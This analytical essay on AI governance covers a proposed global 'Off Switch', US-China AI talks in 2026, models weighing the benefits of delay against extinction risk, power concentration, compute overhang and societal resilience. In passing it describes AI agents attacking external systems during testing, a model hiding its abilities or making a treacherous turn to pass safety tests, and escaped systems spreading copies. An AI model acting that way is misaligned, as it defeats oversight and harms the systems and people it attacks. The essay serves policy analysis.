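Governments that do not want a halt today could still prepare for one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the necessary equipment, laws and institutions an "Off Switch". It would let governments stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary, whereas a company's emergency switch stops that company's own models. The Off Switch could have several levels, so governments could restrict one kind of activity for a few months without stopping everything.

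The proposal is mostly a list of problems. Barnett and Scher ask who should control the switch, how to avoid costly false alarms, and how to keep a would-be dictator or a misaligned AI system from seizing it. They also ask whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what law. A switch that worked only in the United States might be a reasonable first version, though rivals could catch up while American development was halted.

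Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives: an American national project to win the race, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The standoff needs little cooperation, but it works only if each state can see what the other is building and disrupt it in time. Security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting a rival government in. As one would expect from researchers at MIRI, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as low only for their own plan.

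Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argued in August 2026 that governments are losing the ability to build such a switch. Barnett describes 15 ways in which this could happen and sorts them by how easily people could reverse them:

| Reversal | What governments could lose control over |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need little compute; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of models that can survive on their own |
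| Difficult | Chips spread over many owners; more chip factories; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a world with more competing powers |
| Possible | Cheating on chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The problem would change most once a dangerous model existed, because a government that deleted it could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. The weights of the largest public models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and companies make many copies during training. Without that proof, rivals would have a reason to keep or build a dangerous model of their own.

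The evidence that the window is closing is stronger for AI methods than for the supply of chips. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that Huawei will not be a large second source of chips before 2028, so governments probably still have time to start counting chips. But methods are improving fast, and companies are openly trying to automate AI research. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 3 to 60 times. At 60 times, 16 chips could do the work of 960 after a year.

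Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and takes this as a reason to act early. This argument is flawed because it would justify acting early at any time, however great the burden. It is more persuasive here because the recommended steps are fairly undemanding. Governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, make companies disclose their models' capabilities, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it. They would also use export controls to keep chip production concentrated, although such controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

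Inspections may be the hardest thing for governments to accept, because some AI chips are in secret military sites. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI would be harder to monitor than missiles, however, because AI models can be copied onto a disk.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

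The US and Chinese governments are still far from any of this. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced two written commitments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. SI is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that surpass humans. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American statement and China's, which is almost identical but says "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree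 to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed that the next round would be in November.

These passages commit the two governments to exchange views and stay in contact. They set no limits on training and require no chip counts or inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

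Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) noted that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

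The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him as saying that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

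The incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might take it for a military attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Washington would have to know what had happened before it could explain, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack in July.

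## The costs of delay and of strong regulatory powers

President Trump objected in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, which is a real drawback. Rules that delay dangerous AI usually delay useful AI as well, and strict rules need an authority strong enough to enforce them. Either the delay or the authority's power could do more harm than the rules prevent.

### What people lose by waiting

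Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he also vividly describes the benefits at stake. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 62 million a year.

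A year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths only if advanced AI ended death as soon as it arrived. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with sceptics, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that clinical trials, which take years, hold up new drugs. If hospitals can test only a limited number of drugs at once, AI-designed drugs will have to wait for trials, and a year's delay in AI will delay cures by less than a year. In that case, speeding up trials might save more lives than speeding up AI.

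The deaths that AI could have prevented during a delay also have to be weighed against the risk of extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Even if AI would have prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.76 points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough. This calculation counts every death equally and ignores future generations.

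The economic loss could also be large. If AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave people about 8% poorer at every later date for as long as the fast growth lasted.

How much people lose depends on what the rule restricts. Calero notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a ban on new data centres would hold back narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A cap on research compute would not affect such tools and could free chips for customers. The early pause in Gan's model is much harsher, but even under that pause customers lose only 13% of the value of their services over five years.

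### How much risk the gains could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built a model of this trade-off that appeared in a journal in 2024. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer at a rate *g* but carries a yearly risk *δ* of killing everyone. If people run it for *T* years, their expected wellbeing is proportional to

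e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *c*₀ is consumption today and *u* is the wellbeing people get from consumption. The first factor is the chance of survival, which falls with time, and the second is life for the survivors, which improves.

People should stop running the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches *g*/*δ*. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value today is about 6. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, another year of running the AI adds 10% to consumption. The expected loss of life is equivalent to 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, so it is worth continuing. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

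How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which Jones calls *γ*. For someone who becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
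| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones made up the yearly risk for illustration, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, and no society in the table should run the AI at all. A society with a *γ* of 1 that believed the risk was 1% when it was 2% would run the AI for 40 years and face a 55% chance of extinction. A society with a *γ* of 2, which values extra wealth less, would face a risk of about 9% from the same mistake.

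Longer lives change the result more than greater wealth does. In a second model, Jones assumes that people face a one-time risk when they adopt the AI. With a *γ* of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. But if the AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept a 29% risk for the same growth.

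Giving more weight to the future lowers the risk accepted in exchange for infinite consumption from 7% to 3% if lives don't get longer, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they do.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) added this possibility in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that pausing first is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would think it worse, because extinction also ends everything that might have come later.

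### Why a late pause may be better

Bostrom gives longer lives even more weight. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it goes well and medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

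This compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk. Waiting may reduce the danger, but people die in the meantime. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 50% risk and later years of life count as much as earlier ones. Using Bostrom's life expectancies, the best delay is about four years if safety research halves the risk each year, and about nine years if it removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If it removes only a hundredth, launching at once is better, because people would die of other causes faster than research could protect them.

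The best launch time also differs from person to person. Old and seriously ill people have more reason to want an early launch than healthy young people, who lose less by waiting.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but have not yet put it to wide use, because they can then test the system itself instead of weaker predecessors and use it to help with the research. He assumes very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An earlier pause would come when extra time is less useful, and if people decided it had been pointless, they might refuse to pause later.

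The argument for a late pause assumes that people can safely hold a very capable system while they study it. In most of Bostrom's models, the AI cannot cause a catastrophe until someone launches it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a company that underestimated its system could lose control in the middle of the pause. Bostrom's model of safety testing also assumes that more dangerous systems fail their tests more often, which would not be true of a system making the treacherous turn he described in 2014.

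Häggström dislikes the paper's overall message and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom himself says the paper leaves out important factors. It considers only people who are already alive, which Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, regards as a glaring moral omission. But Carlsmith adds that a civilisation also faces background risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If safe superintelligence would reduce those risks, a long delay could also harm future generations.

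### A few people in charge

A government that could stop dangerous AI everywhere would have enormous power, and it might not give that power up. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, written by someone who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, argues that severe control of the world's compute could create a permanent authoritarian society, and that this could be worse than extinction. The danger is greatest when democracy is already weakening, since leaders could use the controls to stay in office.

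Supporters of chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium. The essay rejects the comparison because uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control it without watching what people do with the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The essay's author spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous ones without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

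A control regime could prevent loss of control, as its designers intended, and still leave a dictator in command of every advanced AI system and almost everyone else with no say. Suppose the regime lowers the chance of losing control from 20% to 5%. If a permanent dictatorship is as bad as losing control, the regime is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than 15 percentage points. If a dictatorship is twice as bad, the limit is 7.5 points. According to the essay, severe controls probably add more risk than they remove, but it gives no estimate.

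Leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher's view that the first laboratory to achieve recursive self-improvement could, in effect, end up many years ahead of its rivals. Both strong regulation and its absence could therefore let a few people dominate, but only regulation involves an authority that voters or courts might restrain.

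Giving regulators narrower powers is one way to reduce the danger. The essay accepts some export controls and rules requiring companies to verify their customers' identities. MIRI's proposed agreement is much stricter, but it would still leave clusters of up to 16 advanced chips unmonitored, so inspectors would not need to inspect ordinary people's computers. As training methods improved, however, the authority would have to either inspect more people or accept more danger from AI.

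Rules that apply equally to every company, such as a fixed compute cap, would make it harder for officials to reward their friends. But the rules would also have to apply to the government. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less openness and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup.

Outside checks could restrain the regulator as well as the companies. For example, a law could let an agency stop a training run but not use the models itself, give companies a right to appeal to a court, and make the agency's powers expire unless the legislature renewed them. Such checks are weakest in an emergency, when officials want to act fast and the public is frightened, and a badly underestimated AI system would create an emergency.

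Leicht expects politicians without a better plan to shut down a laboratory or two, or to ban new models, which is a reason to prepare modest controls early. He argues that the worst outcome for supporters of rapid progress would be a crackdown close to nationalisation, which a slower pace might prevent.

### Progress stored up during a pause

Work on chips and training methods can continue while companies pause the training of new models, and Calero calls the resulting unused progress an overhang. If better methods make training 3.5 times as efficient each year and compute doubles every six months, a company that stops only its training runs for a year can restart with 14 times as much effective compute. Its next model could be almost as capable as if the company had never stopped, and nobody would have been able to learn from the models in between.

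Calero thinks time is most valuable in what he calls a critical window, when models are close enough to a danger for researchers to study it well but not yet dangerous. Suppose models normally take six months to pass through this window. If companies pause for six months beforehand and then continue at their old speed, researchers still get six months in the window. If stored-up progress makes development a fifth faster after the pause, they get five months. If a regulator instead halves the speed of development throughout the window, researchers get a year.

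A large overhang also makes any limit harder to enforce. As a forbidden level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, more companies and countries can reach it, and each has more to gain from cheating. Calero therefore prefers limits that slow development without stopping it, because gradual progress uses up some of the overhang.

Calero recommends a hard cap on the compute a company uses for research, a tax that rises with use below that cap, and a limit on each training run as a backstop. The final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's research compute, so limiting it alone would leave most work on new methods unrestricted. He favours caps for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and taxes for harms that grow gradually, such as unemployment. A tax lets the most valuable work continue, but it slows companies less as they become willing to pay more.

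In Gan's model, fast progress after a pause is an advantage because people spend less time running each dangerous AI model, but Calero considers it a disadvantage because researchers have less time to learn from each one. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is and how dangerous the models are to run. Calero himself warns that staying in the window without doing useful work could make things worse.

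Besides the problem of stored-up progress, Leicht expects a complete pause to hurt investment and lead some developers to seek other routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones that need fewer chips and attract less attention. Democracies now control most of the chip supply, but that might not last through a pause. Leicht would instead combine limits on compute with safety tests that companies must pass and a limit on how much progress they may make at a time.

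*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that a pause gives people time to improve the situation instead of making them start from scratch. It also argues that the overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when people no longer take part in AI research. This weakens the case against a pause, but it also means a brief pause would achieve little unless people used it to prevent that acceleration.

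A regulator with an adjustable limit could loosen it because models look safe, just as a model learns to hide its abilities. Companies would also lobby for a looser limit at every review. Raising the limit on a fixed schedule, unless officials find a reason to delay, would give companies less to lobby for, but it would also let development speed up if officials missed the danger.

### Building the brakes

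Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, accepts most of these drawbacks and still favours restraint. He argues that if people need more time to make the next generation of AI safe and have no way to get it, they will fail. Anyone who thinks this could happen but opposes all restraint is in effect planning to die in that case. Carlsmith therefore wants people to start "building the brakes", so that they could slow down if the evidence warranted it. He finds building the brakes easier to justify than using them now, although he thinks a wiser civilisation would probably already be using them.

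Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about national rules, at least compared with international ones. He thinks it should be illegal to proceed with potentially catastrophic AI until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He would also require companies to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

International restraint is harder, but Carlsmith, like Roussel and colleagues, doesn't think countries are bound to race. In his example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 10% if both hold back and 50% if one rushes ahead alone.

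He finds it harder to say what should happen during a slowdown. A complete ban is the simplest option to design, but he doubts that it could last for decades, because better methods would keep making hidden compute more useful. He would rather let safety research continue and approve further progress once it is safe enough. But to judge each other's models, countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets. They might also end up with one central project, which would bring back the danger of concentrated power. He also worries that restraint could give authoritarian states an advantage or provoke a political backlash.

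Carlsmith makes a good case for preparing to slow down, but his argument is less useful for deciding when to do so. That decision requires what he calls risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger. If people underestimate a system, they may not slow down even when they are well prepared to.

### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues think the debate pays too little attention to what happens after someone builds a capable model. They expect AI to be transformative but think people and organisations will change more slowly than models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). With Bommasani, they are starting a research organisation, STABL, to study how institutions should adapt. They treat alignment as only one of many defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

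They agree that slowing change can gain valuable time. But they object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake, and want to reform them so that people can benefit from AI sooner. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, restricting a few leading companies will not be enough.

Their doubts about runaway progress rest partly on experiments in which AI agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. These results are a good reason to question whether AI can run a whole research programme, but they are less reassuring about a system that escapes, because breaking into computers is the kind of well-specified task that AI does best.

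People can build resilience without knowing exactly what an AI system can do, which helps when they have underestimated it. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, based on the premise that tests of the models themselves predict risk poorly. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is better prepared for an escaped AI system, a criminal's attack or an ordinary software failure.

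Better computer security could also slow the spread of an escaped system. If the number of copies doubled every two hours instead of every half hour, it would grow less than threefold in 2 hours and 48 minutes, instead of almost 50-fold. People would have much more time to cut off networks and warn others, though they would still have to find the copies.

Resilience cannot bring back an escaped system or make it safe. A system that is far better at hacking than the engineers who protected a network might break in even if the network had withstood weaker attackers. Backups and stronger passwords also do little against a system that gains influence by persuading people, or by becoming so useful that nobody wants to remove it.

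Critical infrastructure may be getting less resilient. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of its core functions in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Defenders could also fall behind because, as Leicht argues, they may still be dealing with a powerful private model when an equally capable one becomes public. Slower AI development would give them more time to repair software and practise working without AI. If a country could keep its power, hospitals and banks running for several weeks without AI, its officials could shut down a suspect system before they were sure it was dangerous.
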